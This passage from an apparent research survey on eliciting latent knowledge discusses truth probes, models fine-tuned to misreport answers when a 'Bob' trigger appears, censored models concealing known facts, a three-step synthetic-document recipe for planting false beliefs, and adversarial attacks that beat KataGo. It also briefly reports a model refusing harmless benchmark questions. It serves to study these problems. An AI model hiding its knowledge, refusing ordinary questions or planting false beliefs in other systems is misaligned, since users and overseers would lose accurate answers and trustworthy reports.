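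Internal representations can change during a conversation too. In *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026) trained a probe to separate true from false answers inside Google's Gemma 3. In some training examples, a user had asked for the opposite of every true answer, so that the probe wouldn't simply track which answer the model was supposed to give. The researchers then had Gemma process existing conversations as if it had taken part in them, including one about whether an AI was conscious. The probe still worked on general questions, such as whether sound can travel through a vacuum, but its classifications reversed on questions related to the conversation, such as whether the model had subjective experiences.

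Gemma's beliefs may have changed, or it may have started playing a character, in which case the probe was detecting what was true for the character. Lampinen and colleagues think their results fit the second explanation, and the effect was much weaker when Gemma read a science-fiction story, which was more clearly fictional. Either way, developers who trained a reporter on short, neutral questions couldn't assume that it would still work at the end of a long conversation.

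How much a model's beliefs shift seems to depend on the subject. *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models* (2025) reports a 54.7% shift in GPT-5's stated beliefs after ten rounds of discussion about moral dilemmas and questions about safety. When models had to choose between tools, their choices shifted in line with their stated beliefs. *Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language Models* (2026) tests 12 models on more factual subjects. The median stability score was 0.88 for the locations of cities and 0.71 for the medical uses of treatments. In 83.3% of model-subject combinations, less stable beliefs shifted more when someone repeatedly challenged the model.

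It is reasonable to change a belief in response to evidence, as when a doctor revises a diagnosis after a test result. But a conversation in which another AI discusses its consciousness is hardly evidence about whether Gemma has experiences, so Gemma's reversal looks more like role-play or confusion than learning.

### What would settle the dispute

Part of the disagreement is about what "belief" means. Smith and colleagues say a system has a belief to the extent that people can predict its behavior by supposing it does. By that standard, the best models in Smolin and Wilder's experiment have beliefs about the cases they judged. Some philosophers hold that a belief also requires an internal structure that represents the claim, and behavior alone can't establish that a system has one.

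For ELK, it matters more whether one representation drives everything a model does about a given fact. To test this, researchers could infer z from a model's decisions, find an internal representation that matches it, and alter that representation to see whether all 16 answers shift together. They would need to repeat the test in long conversations. They would also need to include questions where people are wrong and the model has better information, because otherwise a representation of human opinion could pass. If one representation passed all these tests, a reporter would have something definite to report. If altering it changed the model's bets but not its diagnoses, the model would have no single belief about the patient.

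To test for confused concepts, researchers would need a world whose rules they know. They could simulate a hospital where a virus spreads by touch and train a predictor only on records of air quality and illness. They could then use several elicitation methods to ask the predictor whether a virus is present. If methods that agreed on other questions produced conflicting answers to this one, that would be good evidence that the predictor has no belief about viruses to report.

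## What belief-reading methods report when the belief is false

When a model believes something false, a method that accurately reads its beliefs will return a wrong answer. Elicitation can therefore catch a model's mistakes only if the available methods track the truth rather than the model's beliefs. Most elicitation experiments can't show whether they do, because they use models that know the right answer but don't give it.

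### Models that withhold the right answer

In *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023) built such models on purpose by fine-tuning each one to answer correctly when the prompt contained the name "Alice" and to make a systematic mistake when it contained "Bob". In arithmetic, for instance, a model given a "Bob" prompt accepts a sum only if its first digit is one too high. For 12 + 34, it accepts 46 when the prompt contains "Alice" and 56 when it contains "Bob". They made 96 of these "quirky" models, one for each combination of eight base models and 12 sets of questions.

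Mallen and colleagues then trained probes on the models' activations, using only Alice's prompts, and tried them on Bob's. They scored each probe by how often it ranked a true statement above a false one, so that guessing earns 0.5. The hardest test used probes trained on Alice's easy questions and applied them to Bob's difficult ones. The best probe scored 0.79. A probe trained to give Bob's answers scored 0.53, and one trained on correct labels for Alice scored 0.87. The best probe therefore recovered

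(0.79 − 0.53) / (0.87 − 0.53),

or about three quarters of the gap. When the questions were no harder than the ones in training, the best probe recovered 89%.

The top of this scale is 0.87 rather than 1, presumably in part because the models couldn't answer some questions even as Alice. The formula doesn't count those questions against the probe. Mallen and colleagues describe ELK as a search for patterns in a network that "robustly track the true state of the world", but they assume that the model is knowledgeable. Under that assumption, a probe that reads the model's beliefs and a probe that tracks the truth get the same score.

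The same problem affects an experiment on models not built for research. Chinese developers train their language models to avoid or misstate politically sensitive subjects, such as the 1989 Tiananmen Square protests. Casademunt, Cywiński and colleagues (2026), in *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation*, chose 90 questions that the openly available Qwen3 models often answered falsely. To list correct facts, they asked an uncensored model, GPT-4.1-mini, each question 20 times. They kept more than 1,500 facts that came up at least three times and that another model confirmed.

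Over ten attempts at each question, the smaller of two Qwen3 models stated 26% of these facts. After fine-tuning on honest conversations that contained nothing about the censored topics, it stated 73%, so it must already have known the additional facts. The models could also recognize their own falsehoods. When Casademunt and colleagues showed a model one of its own answers as if another model had written it, the model judged the answer's accuracy almost as well as GPT-4.1-mini did. Probes trained on unrelated statements were about as accurate as these judgments for the smaller model and less accurate for the larger one.

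This is good evidence that elicitation works on knowledge that training has taught a model to suppress. The 27% of facts that never came out are harder to interpret. The model may still have been hiding some, and it may never have learned others. On some subjects it may even believe the official account, in which case a perfect elicitation method would return that account and the benchmark would score it as a failure.

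In one of the most effective techniques, Casademunt and colleagues had the model continue a text that contrasted a censored AI's answer with an "unbiased" AI's answer. This produces what the model expects an unbiased AI to write, which seems likely to be mistaken for what the model itself believes. On these topics, that answer is close to both the truth and the model's own belief, but the three could differ on a question where the model disagreed with sources it considered unbiased.

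### Planting a false belief

To separate knowledge from truth, researchers need a model that is sincerely wrong about something they know. Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, produced some with *synthetic document finetuning* (SDF), which plants a belief in a model by training it on many generated documents that assume the belief is true. One of their false facts was that bakers normally bake cakes at 450°F, when the usual temperature is 350°F. The method has three steps:

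1. Write several paragraphs describing a world in which the fact is true, with supporting background and consequences.
2. Have a language model write thousands of varied documents set in that world, such as news articles, textbook passages and academic papers, and then revise them.
3. Fine-tune the target model on 40,000 of these documents mixed with 40,000 ordinary web pages. Without the web pages, the model tends to bring up the fact in unrelated conversations.

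Slocum and colleagues planted 24 false facts, ranging from plausible to absurd, in Llama 3.3 70B, an open model from Meta. They usually planted one at a time. Some concerned events after the model's training data ended, such as Indonesia withdrawing its application to join the BRICS group of countries. Others changed the outcome of an earlier event or misstated a technical detail, such as how Roman concrete repairs itself. The ones they called "egregious" contradicted basic knowledge. One was that gravity weakens with the cube of distance instead of the square.

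A model can repeat a claim without believing it, so Slocum and colleagues measured what they call *belief depth* in three ways. They tested whether the model uses the claim in tasks that never mention it (generality), whether it still holds the belief under scrutiny and argument (robustness), and whether its activations represent the claim in the same way as things it learned normally.

The planted facts generalized well. A model with the baking belief used the wrong temperature when asked to write code for a smart oven. The belief also affected its estimate of a bakery's maintenance budget, because hotter ovens wear out sooner. These tasks look nothing like the training documents, so the model had learned more than a phrase to repeat.

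### Asking the model what it really believes

The robustness tests resemble attempts to elicit the model's knowledge. In one, Slocum and colleagues told the model that it had just been finetuned on something false and should "answer according to what you actually believe, not what you were taught." The model still asserted the planted facts almost as often as it did without this instruction.

The same instruction mostly elicited the falsehood from the finetuned model, but it worked much better on a model that had received the false fact only in its system prompt, the standing instructions that a developer writes. That model treated the fact as true in ordinary tasks but often dropped it when told to say what it believed, apparently because its underlying true belief had not changed.

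Another language model also debated the finetuned model for four turns, pointing out contradictions and trying to persuade it that its belief was false. The finetuned model usually kept the belief, and often tried to persuade its opponent by citing details from the invented world.

Slocum and colleagues also tested whether longer reasoning would weaken a model's false beliefs. They planted six facts in Qwen3-32B, which reasons in writing before it answers. They asked for up to 30 steps of reasoning, told it to think for anywhere from five seconds to a working day, and set fixed budgets of text. None of these methods consistently weakened the beliefs. The researchers stopped at about 1,200 tokens (word fragments) of reasoning because the model repeated itself beyond that.

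In one answer about cakes, Qwen3 mentioned that 350°F was common advice but settled on 450°F. The model therefore still contained the correct temperature, as a fact about what people say. A reporter that looked for common opinion would have given that temperature, while a faithful reporter of the model's belief would have given the wrong one. This is the opposite of the SmartVault with a hacked camera, where the human simulator is wrong and the direct translator is right.

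### Reading planted beliefs with probes

Slocum and colleagues trained ordinary truth probes on general-knowledge questions and applied them to the planted facts. In most cases, the probes classified the planted falsehood as true and the fact it had replaced as false. This is the correct result for checking the model's honesty, since the model says 450°F and believes it, but it doesn't help a developer find the mistake.

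The probes gave similar results when the false fact was only in the system prompt, even though models often abandoned such facts under questioning. So a "true" reading from one of these probes doesn't show that a belief is deep. The model may only be treating the statement as true for that conversation.

Slocum and colleagues then trained a stricter kind of probe specifically to pick out planted falsehoods. They planted 20 false facts and 20 true ones together in a smaller model, Llama 3.1 8B. With 20 more facts that they hadn't planted, they had 60 subjects. They trained each probe on 59 of these and tested it on the one left out. The probes detected most of the falsehoods but missed the most plausible ones, including all the invented events from after the model's training data ended and three of the five altered versions of earlier events.

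This stricter probe may partly have learned to recognize planted facts instead of mistakes, and it was trained on labels that only someone who already knew which facts were false could supply. When Slocum and colleagues examined one of these probes, they found that it relied on features that respond to how normal a text seems. The generated documents used more words expressing surprise than ordinary web pages do. The true planted facts controlled for some differences of this kind, but perhaps not for that one. A vault's AI that learned the wrong weight limit from a misprinted manual would have read ordinary text without those words, so the probe might miss its mistake.

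The egregious falsehoods were much less likely than the others to survive scrutiny, and even the ordinary probes often failed to classify them as true. A model trained on the false law of gravity used it to solve physics problems, but identified it as an error when asked what was wrong with a passage that stated it.

The likely reason is that a false law of gravity conflicts with much else the model knows, so questions that draw on that knowledge can expose the mistake. A false belief about which tour a golfer chose to join conflicts with very little. If so, elicitation can catch false beliefs that the model's other knowledge contradicts. That would be valuable, but it offers the least protection against plausible, isolated mistakes, such as the wrong weight limit for an alarm.

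### Facts supplied in the prompt

SDF normally requires a separate training run for each set of facts. Sutradhar and Roger (2026), in *Can You Make Models Believe False Facts in the Prompt?*, tried to train a single model to believe whatever false fact appeared in a marked part of its prompt. They used the same kind of generated documents, covering thousands of invented facts, and put a statement of the relevant fact before each document. They tested the model on facts it hadn't seen in training.

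An answer counted as showing belief only if the model acted on the fact and never cited the prompt as its source, even in its written reasoning. On simple questions, the original Qwen3-8B met this standard at a rate of 0.09, partly because it nearly always cited the prompt when it went along with the fact. The rate rose to 0.65 after training on 100 facts and to 0.86 after training on 10,000. The rate also rose on false facts from two public datasets, but stayed lower.

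A model could learn to behave this way while still representing the facts as false. To check, Sutradhar and Roger used the *Jacobian lens*, which estimates which words an activation in the middle of the network pushes the model toward, including words the model never writes. They measured how strongly words like "false", "wrong" and "mistaken" appeared in the lens's output while the model answered. These words appeared strongly when the original model processed the trained model's answers about a false fact, but in the trained model they appeared about as weakly as for a true fact.

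This suggests that the trained model had accepted the fact, though the lens is imprecise. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, explain that the lens averages over many positions in a text, some of which add mostly noise. They describe an improved version that better reveals the intermediate steps in a model's reasoning. The measurement is worth repeating with that version, because a noisy tool could miss a weak signal of disbelief.

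The behavioral evidence is more mixed. When a user twice insisted that reliable sources said the opposite, the model gave up its facts more easily than models trained by SDF on those same facts. This means its beliefs were shallower than the ones Slocum and colleagues planted, and its egregious beliefs were again among the weakest. The beliefs could still have been sincere, since a person can believe something and be easy to talk out of it.

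Sutradhar and Roger then rewarded the model for using a fact without mentioning the prompt. This raised its scores, in some tests to the level of ordinary SDF. They warn that these scores are harder to trust because the reward closely resembled the measure of belief. The model may simply have learned not to mention the prompt.

The warning applies to any developer who trains against a belief-reading method. Suppose a probe shows that the vault's AI wrongly believes the alarm will tolerate 5 kg, and the developer trains the AI until the probe reads "3 kg". The AI may have changed its belief, or its activations may have changed just enough to alter the reading. To find out, the developer would need a measure not used in the training, such as whether the AI now refuses to put a 4 kg display case on the pedestal.

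### Turning activations into text

A probe answers only the question it was built for. Newer tools produce open-ended descriptions of a model's activations, so they can bring up beliefs that nobody thought to ask about. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, built one from two modified copies of the model under study. The first copy receives an activation, which is a long list of numbers, and writes a short description of it. The second sees only the description and tries to reconstruct the numbers. Training rewards them for making

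‖h − ĥ‖²

small, where h is the original activation and ĥ is the reconstruction. A good description is therefore one that preserves the information in the activation.

This objective does not depend on whether the model is right. If an activation encodes the belief that cakes bake at 450°F, a description that mentions 450°F should improve the reconstruction, and one that corrects it to 350°F should make the reconstruction worse.

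In one test, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues gave Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 an arithmetic problem whose answer was 491 and a calculator tool they had rigged to return 492. The model answered 491 without mentioning the conflict. The descriptions suggested that it had worked out 491 before using the tool and relied on that result, and a separate analysis of its internal features supported this. The model's belief happened to be correct, but if it had miscalculated and the tool had been right, the descriptions would presumably have shown the wrong number in the same way.

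Such a description can still help people find a mistake when they have other evidence to compare it with. An early version of Opus 4.6 sometimes replied in Russian to messages entirely in English. The descriptions indicated that, long before it replied, the model had concluded from spurious cues that the user's first language was Russian. Nobody had deliberately planted this false belief. The researchers recognized it as unfounded by comparing it with the messages, which gave little support for it. They suspected faulty training data and found examples that paired prompts translated into English with replies left in the original language.

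These tools may also be more trustworthy than asking the model. A follow-up question works only if the model answers honestly, whereas training rewards the autoencoder for preserving what is in the activation, whether or not the model would report it. This matters more as models write out less of their reasoning. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning.

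But the descriptions contain errors of their own, sometimes mentioning details that aren't in the text the model was reading. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) cautions that claims about the model's reasoning could be wrong in the same way and are harder to check. Anthropic's researchers look for themes that recur across many descriptions and try to confirm them by other methods. How often a theme appears also isn't the probability the model assigns to it. If 20% of transcripts produce descriptions suggesting that the model suspects a test, the model doesn't necessarily put the chance of a test at 20%.

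### When the tool has its own beliefs

A tool that describes a model's activations in words is itself a language model, so its descriptions may reflect its own knowledge instead of what the model under study believes. Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2025) examined two earlier tools of this kind in *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* On a standard set of questions, such as which currency a country uses, a plain language model given only the original text did as well as the tools that were given activations. Good scores on those questions were therefore weak evidence that the tools could read activations.

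The researchers then taught a target model about invented people with invented attributes, which the describing model had never encountered. Both tools scored zero on all six attributes, including the person's country and favorite food. After the describing model had learned about the invented people too, it could name many of their attributes, even when the researchers gave it activations from a target model that had never learned about them. From those activations, it got the favorite food right up to 45% of the time, although a faithful reading would have produced no answer.

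This kind of failure could make a tool appear to catch mistakes. Suppose the vault's AI believes the misprinted weight limit of 5 kg, and the describing model has read the correction to 3 kg. It might then describe the AI's activations as representing a limit of 3 kg. That is the true limit, but it isn't what the AI believes, so anyone relying on the description would wrongly expect the AI to refuse a 4 kg display case. A second model's opinion can be very useful, but people should ask for it directly and treat it as such.

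Natural language autoencoders start as copies of the target model, which reduces this problem because both have roughly the same knowledge, but they also have the same mistakes. If the target has learned the wrong weight limit, the copy that describes its activations probably has too, and any guess the copy makes to fill a gap will tend to agree with the target. Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues didn't test these autoencoders, and their experiments used models of about 8 billion parameters, so it isn't clear how much of the problem remains in larger systems.

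### From planted beliefs to natural mistakes

The experiments with SDF give the best evidence so far that belief-reading methods return false beliefs as readily as true ones, at least when the falsehood is plausible. But a planted belief is an unusual kind of mistake, because tens of thousands of documents support it and all of them agree. A model that picks up an error in ordinary training may have seen it only twice, alongside conflicting reports, or may have wrongly inferred it from true information. It might be easier to argue the model out of such an error, and a probe might show uncertainty.

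Natural mistakes may also be harder to catch than those implanted by SDF, because a model that has been wrong from the start has no earlier belief to recover. SDF usually overwrites something the model had already learned, and traces of the earlier belief can survive, as the correct baking temperature did.

Another limit is the size of the models. Slocum and colleagues' main experiments used a model with 70 billion parameters, released in 2024, and Sutradhar and Roger's used models with between 7 and 27 billion. A more capable model knows more that could contradict a falsehood, and may be better at noticing the conflict. Slocum and colleagues instead found that SDF was more effective on larger models among those they tested, but they didn't test any as large as today's strongest systems.

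A better experiment would create the errors during the model's original training. Researchers could choose 400 facts and edit the training data so that every document that states a given fact gives the same wrong answer. They would leave indirect evidence of the truth for half of the facts, such as recipes whose cooking times make sense only at 350°F, and remove it for the rest. They could then train the model to misreport some of its beliefs, both true and false, as Mallen and colleagues did with Bob. A separate team that didn't know which facts had changed would test the model with probes, direct questions and tools that describe activations.

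If a method returned the false answer for every edited fact, including the ones the model had learned to lie about, it would be reading only the model's beliefs. If it returned the truth only where indirect evidence remained, elicitation could catch mistakes that conflict with the model's other knowledge. If it returned the truth even after the researchers had removed all the evidence, the truth would have to come from another source, most likely the knowledge of the people or models applying the method.

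Researchers could afford this with a small model, but training a frontier model from scratch on deliberately corrupted data would be extremely expensive. For the strongest models, they would probably have to use mistakes the models already make.

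## Whether highly capable systems still hold false beliefs

Some very strong systems make mistakes that researchers can study closely. If such mistakes disappear as systems improve, honest answers will eventually be true, and solving ELK might be enough. Friedl and colleagues prove that honest answers will be true for sufficiently capable agents. But if the mistakes persist where people can't check, an honest system will keep giving false answers to the questions ELK was meant for.

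The best-documented case is KataGo, an open-source program that plays the board game Go. In July 2026 the world's top-ranked player, Shin Jin-seo, beat it two games to one, but with a two-stone head start. In the deciding game he also had five hours to think, while KataGo had 20 seconds a move, according to the Hong Kong newspaper 信報財經新聞 (2026).

### KataGo and the circular groups

In Go, a player captures a connected group of stones by filling all of its *liberties*, the empty points next to it. KataGo learned mostly by playing against itself. Its neural network suggests moves and estimates the chance of winning, and a search then explores the promising sequences of moves.

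Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained an adversary program solely to beat the Go program KataGo. The adversary started from random play and faced early, weak versions of KataGo, then stronger ones, then ones that searched further ahead. It learned to trick KataGo into passing too soon, which ended the game. The researchers blocked that trick with a fixed rule and trained another adversary, which got KataGo to build a large ring of stones and then captured the whole ring.

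The adversary won 97.3% of 1,000 games against a KataGo that searched 4,096 positions per move, a setting at which KataGo is much stronger than any human. Yet the adversary is bad at Go and loses to amateurs. One of the researchers, Kellin Pelrine, learned its strategy from the game records and won more than 90% of his games against a top-ranked KataGo bot without help from a computer. He even won after giving the bot a nine-stone head start.

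In a typical loss, KataGo estimated its chance of winning at above 99% for most of the game. The estimate then fell sharply, often just one move before the adversary captured the ring.

A perfect direct translator attached to KataGo in the middle of such a game would have said that KataGo was almost certain to win. This would have accurately reported the network's estimate, but the estimate was false. The error was in the belief itself, since KataGo chooses its moves using this estimate and left the ring to die. A human simulator would have done better if it had copied a spectator who knew the trick.

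### Why training left the mistake in place

In the online discussion of *There are probably no superhuman Go AIs*, KataGo's creator, David Wu, suggested why it misjudges ring-shaped groups. The network seems to count liberties by passing running totals from stone to neighboring stone. This works when the group branches like a tree, but in a ring the totals can travel around and the network can count the same liberties again. KataGo might count eight liberties for a ring that has only four, and so treat it as safe. Wu was more than 70% confident that something like this was happening.

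He estimated that large rings whose survival is in doubt occur in fewer than 0.1% of ordinary games. Even if KataGo misjudged every one of them, correcting the mistake would change the result of at most one game in a thousand, so training does little to push it toward a more complicated method. But an opponent who can produce a ring in almost every game can use the same mistake to beat KataGo 97% of the time. People could therefore learn almost nothing about the flaw from KataGo's average record.

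KataGo's developers responded by starting a small share of its practice games from positions with rings. The original adversary then won none of 50 games against one of the new networks, but it started winning again after further training. In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested later KataGo networks and two other defenses. For one defense, they alternated for nine rounds between training an attacker and training KataGo to beat it. For the other, they built a new Go program on a transformer, the type of network behind language models, in case KataGo's older design caused the weakness.

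| Go program | Positions searched per move | Attacker's win rate | Tested by |
|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, 2022 | 4,096 | 97% | Wang and colleagues |
| KataGo, 2022 | 10 million | 72% | Wang and colleagues |
| KataGo, May 2023, after some practice with rings | 4,096 | 47% | Wang and colleagues |
| KataGo, December 2023, after more practice | 4,096 | 65% | Tseng and colleagues |
| KataGo, May 2024 | 65,536 | 56% | Tseng and colleagues |
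| KataGo after nine rounds of attack and defense | 65,536 | 42% | Tseng and colleagues |
| New transformer program | 65,536 | 78% | Tseng and colleagues |

Every attack in the table uses a ring. People see the variations as minor and find them about equally easy to defend against, but a network that had learned to handle some of them was still vulnerable to others. Tseng and colleagues also found an unrelated flaw, in which KataGo gives up two stones for nothing because it overlooks a rule against repeating positions. Defense still helped, since the attacks became harder to find and more search usually made them less effective.

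The transformer's losses count against the part of Wu's explanation that depends on KataGo's older design. The other part, that rings were too rare in training for the network to learn them properly, is unaffected. KataGo switched to transformer networks for its practice games in August 2026. The new networks are stronger than the old ones, but there is nothing about rings in the project's update log. Tseng's team thought a much deeper transformer might solve the problem, so someone should run their attack on the new networks.

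This is consistent with Friedl and colleagues' theorem, which requires an agent to do well under every possible change to its situation. It shows that a system can beat every human in ordinary play and still be far from meeting that condition.

### Good predictions from a bad map

KataGo's picture of the board is mostly right but has a gap. A model can also predict well when its whole picture is wrong. In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, Vafa and colleagues (2024) trained transformers on routes between the start and end points of real taxi rides in Manhattan. The models became good at planning routes, but when the researchers reconstructed the street map implied by the models' choices, it bore little resemblance to Manhattan.

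They tested for coherence in two ways. If two routes end at the same corner, a model with a proper map should allow the same turns after both. If they end at different corners, it should recognize turns that are legal after only one of them. *Toward Consistent World Models with Multi-Token Prediction and Latent Semantic Enhancement* (2026), which tries another training method on the same task, counts a turn as recognized when the model gives it a probability above 1% after one route and below 1% after the other. The original models did poorly on such tests, and this affected their route planning, which broke down when the researchers forced detours that required a model to keep track of its location.

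Part of this failure may have come from the models' design. *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* (2025) reports that deeper networks did substantially better, while wider ones hardly improved. The smaller version of the original model had 12 layers, and the newer study's models had 48. The newer study also avoided trips that needed longer planning than the training routes did, so that poor planning wouldn't be mistaken for a poor map. The results are encouraging for anyone who expects false beliefs to fade, because better networks learned a more accurate map even though no training example required them to produce one. But training still penalizes errors in the map indirectly, since a missing street eventually leads to a wrong turn.

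Planets give training less to work with. Vafa and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, trained a transformer on ten million sequences of planetary positions, and it predicted new orbits accurately. They then fine-tuned it to predict the force on a planet. Under Newton's law,

F = G × m₁ × m₂ / r²,

where m₁ and m₂ are the two masses, r is the distance between them and G is a constant, so doubling the distance cuts the force to a quarter. The model's answers implied a law of gravitation that made no sense.

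This fine-tuning resembles training a reporter, because it adds a way to ask a predictor about something its observations never show directly. The wrong answers could mean that the model had no representation of force, or that it had one and fine-tuning failed to find it. In a separate test, the model learned new tasks from a few examples and showed little tendency to generalize from the quantities that Newtonian mechanics uses, which supports the first explanation.

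The experiment is more relevant to ARC's video predictor, which also learns by forecasting, than to large language models. Such a predictor could forecast accurately and still have the wrong picture of the vault. The experiment isn't evidence that large language models misunderstand gravity, because any current chatbot has read Newton's law many times and can state it.

### Mistakes that repeat

Today's best general models still get some very easy questions wrong. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) contains 544 elementary questions, in 136 families of four close variants. One question is how many of the mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. The researchers asked 18 models each question six times, without tools, and used the results to estimate how often a model would answer all four variants in a family correctly four times each.

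On a single try, the top five models were right 96% to 98% of the time. When all 16 answers had to be right, they averaged 86%, and the best, GPT-6.2 Astra, scored 92%. Claude Opus 5.5 fell from 91% to 63%, partly because it refused to answer some harmless questions.

Gemini 4 Neon's mistakes cluster on particular questions. It was right 96.8% of the time, so if its mistakes were random, it would get all 16 answers right on about 59% of questions (0.968^16). Its actual strict score was 86%. The clustering is stronger for GPT-6.2 Astra, which was wrong on 2.2% of single tries and had a 2.1% chance of getting the same question wrong four times running. Nearly all of its remaining mistakes are therefore ones it makes every time, as we would expect if they came from false beliefs.

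Repeating the question won't expose a mistake like that, and asking a different model may not either. In one family of spatial puzzles, 15 of the 18 models failed on the same variant. The models usually didn't warn that they might be wrong. They declined to give a definite answer in only 4% of wrong responses. Anthropic's models expressed some doubt or offered an alternative in 39% of their failed cases, Google's in 14% and OpenAI's in 7%.

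About three quarters of the wrong answers came from misreading an image, so the exam is mainly evidence about perception. It also exaggerates how often models fail on everyday questions, because Kelly and colleagues kept only questions that some earlier model had gotten wrong. Individual volunteers answered the original question from each family correctly 91% of the time, less often than the top models do on a single try.

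### Where accuracy has risen

Models have improved quickly on these questions. Sixteen of the 18 models came out after the researchers had finished collecting the questions. The strict score rose from 50% for Claude Fable 5.1 to 74% for Claude Fable 5.2, and from 83% for GPT-6 Astra to 92% for GPT-6.2 Astra.

Models have advanced even further in mathematics. Kelly and colleagues cite two examples to show how capable models can be while still failing at simple tasks. One is computer-checked progress on the Navier–Stokes problem about fluid flow. The other is a 2026 proof of the generalized Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture connected with prime numbers, written in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step.

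These results give good reason to trust AI on some hard questions, but a Lean proof is accurate partly because Lean rejects invalid steps. A model may believe many false lemmas while searching for a proof, but its attempts to prove them will fail the check, and it will have to try something else. The correctness of the finished proof is therefore little evidence of how often the model would be right if nothing checked its work.

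Go also has a perfect checker, since the rules determine who won each game. KataGo's mistake survived because its training games seldom contained the positions that would have exposed it. Feedback corrects a false belief only when the relevant cases come up often enough for training to penalize the mistake. For forecasts of public events, this feedback comes late, when the event happens, and the SmartVault's owner may never get feedback that exposes a convincing fake.

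Errors may still fade where there is no feedback, because knowledge gained where feedback exists may carry over. The deeper taxi models support this. How far the knowledge carries over seems to depend on whether the model can check its answer against something. With more reasoning, Gemini 4 Carbon's strict score on mathematical and symbolic tasks in *Humanity's First Exam* rose from 55% to 98%, but its score on visual tasks rose only from 67% to 70%. A model can redo a calculation and catch a mistake, but more reasoning about a misread picture usually starts from the same misreading. Similarly, the planted beliefs that best survived scrutiny were plausible, isolated ones that little else in the model contradicted.

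### What would show that the errors vanish

To find out whether errors disappear on uncheckable questions, researchers need questions that they can check but the model and its trainers cannot. They could replace some of the diamonds in a few hundred real vaults with fakes, keep a sealed record of which ones they replaced, and make sure that neither the record nor any inspection report reached the training data. Unpublished laboratory measurements and unopened archives would serve the same purpose in other fields. The test should include some questions on which expert opinion is wrong.

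They would then test several generations of models on these sealed questions and on equally difficult ones from areas where training does provide feedback. Suppose the error rate on questions from those areas falls from 10% to 1% over three generations (the figures are invented). If the rate on the sealed questions falls from 12% to 1.5%, accuracy is carrying over to them, and the optimists are probably right. If it falls only to 9%, most of the improvement on the other questions depended on feedback.

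An average score wouldn't be enough, because KataGo's strong average performance hid its flaw. The researchers should also train attackers to find sealed questions that the model gets wrong, and check whether each new generation of the model takes much more effort to fool. New attackers kept beating the KataGo networks of 2023 and 2024, sometimes with less than a tenth of the computing power used to train those networks.

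Even a very good result would apply only to questions whose answers affect what the model observes, so it would not cover the undetectable counterfeits.

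## What can be guaranteed about a model's accuracy

The owner of a SmartVault has to decide whether to act on an honest answer before she can find out whether false beliefs fade as models improve. She therefore needs some assurance about how often the model's beliefs are wrong. The limit on wrong answers is the sum of belief error and report error, so she can't calculate it without a figure for belief error.

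A developer's promise that the vault's AI is "99.9% accurate" is too vague to rely on. A usable promise would specify the questions, the conditions, the error rate and the confidence, for example, "On questions about whether a stone is real, in vaults with this camera and today's kinds of fake, the AI is wrong less than once in 1,000 times, and we are 95% confident of that."

It also matters which belief errors the guarantee covers. A model may lack the information and give roughly even odds, confidently believe something false, or lack the concept the question is about, like the hospital AI that explains flu by bad air.

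Other fields have learned to make guarantees of this kind. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) points out that about a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade. Better engineering theory later cut the failure rate to less than 0.4% per decade.

### Checking a random sample

The simplest method is to check some of the model's answers. Let p be the chance that the model is wrong about a question drawn at random. The chance that it gets n independent questions right is (1 − p)ⁿ. To find the largest error rate that fits a perfect record reasonably well, set this chance to 5%:

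(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

When p is small, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so p ≈ 3/n. A higher error rate would produce a perfect record less than 5% of the time, so the tester can be 95% confident that the true error rate is at most 3/n.

The statistician James Hanley published this "rule of three" in 1983. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* recommends it to surgeons, who might otherwise assume that an operation is safe because none of their patients has had a complication.

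To certify fewer than 1 error in 10,000, a tester needs 3/n = 1/10,000, or 30,000 checked questions with no mistakes. If one mistake turns up, the tester needs about 47,000 questions in total. The questions also have to be independent. GPT-6.2 Astra's remaining mistakes on *Humanity's First Exam* mostly recur on the same questions, so asking 300 questions 100 times each would be a much weaker test than asking 30,000 different questions.

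The bound is a cautious limit and shouldn't replace a best estimate. Winkler, Smith and Fryback, in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems*, warn that using it in later decisions can backfire. Suppose jewelers inspect 700 diamonds and find no fakes. The upper bound on the rate of swaps is 3/700, and at that rate a $1,000 inspection of a $1 million diamond would save about $4,300 on average. If the company instead starts by treating all possible rates as equally likely, Bayes' rule gives an estimate of 1/702 and a saving of about $1,400. The Jeffreys prior, another standard starting assumption, gives 0.5/701 and a saving of about $700, which is less than the inspection costs. Winkler and colleagues recommend using what the company knows about thefts instead of a supposedly neutral assumption.

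A sample test compares answers with facts, so it counts wrong answers whether they come from ignorance, confident false beliefs, confused concepts or report errors. But it covers only questions like the ones in the sample. Testing a sample of rooms would confirm that the hospital AI answers "Is a virus present?" correctly in 95% of rooms, but the doctor still wouldn't know whether to trust its advice on door handles.

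An estimated failure rate can also become wrong when conditions change. Dalrymple and colleagues imagine a self-driving car that covers a million miles without a human having to intervene. By the formula above, we can be only 63% confident that its failure rate is below one per million miles, and reaching 95% confidence would take three million miles without an intervention. The estimate may stop holding once other drivers get used to such cars and drive more aggressively around them.

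The main obstacle for ELK is that somebody has to know the right answers. If the company tests its AI on 30,000 questions that people can answer from the video, the bound applies only to questions of that kind. The sample either leaves out vaults with hacked cameras or includes them with the wrong answer marked as correct.

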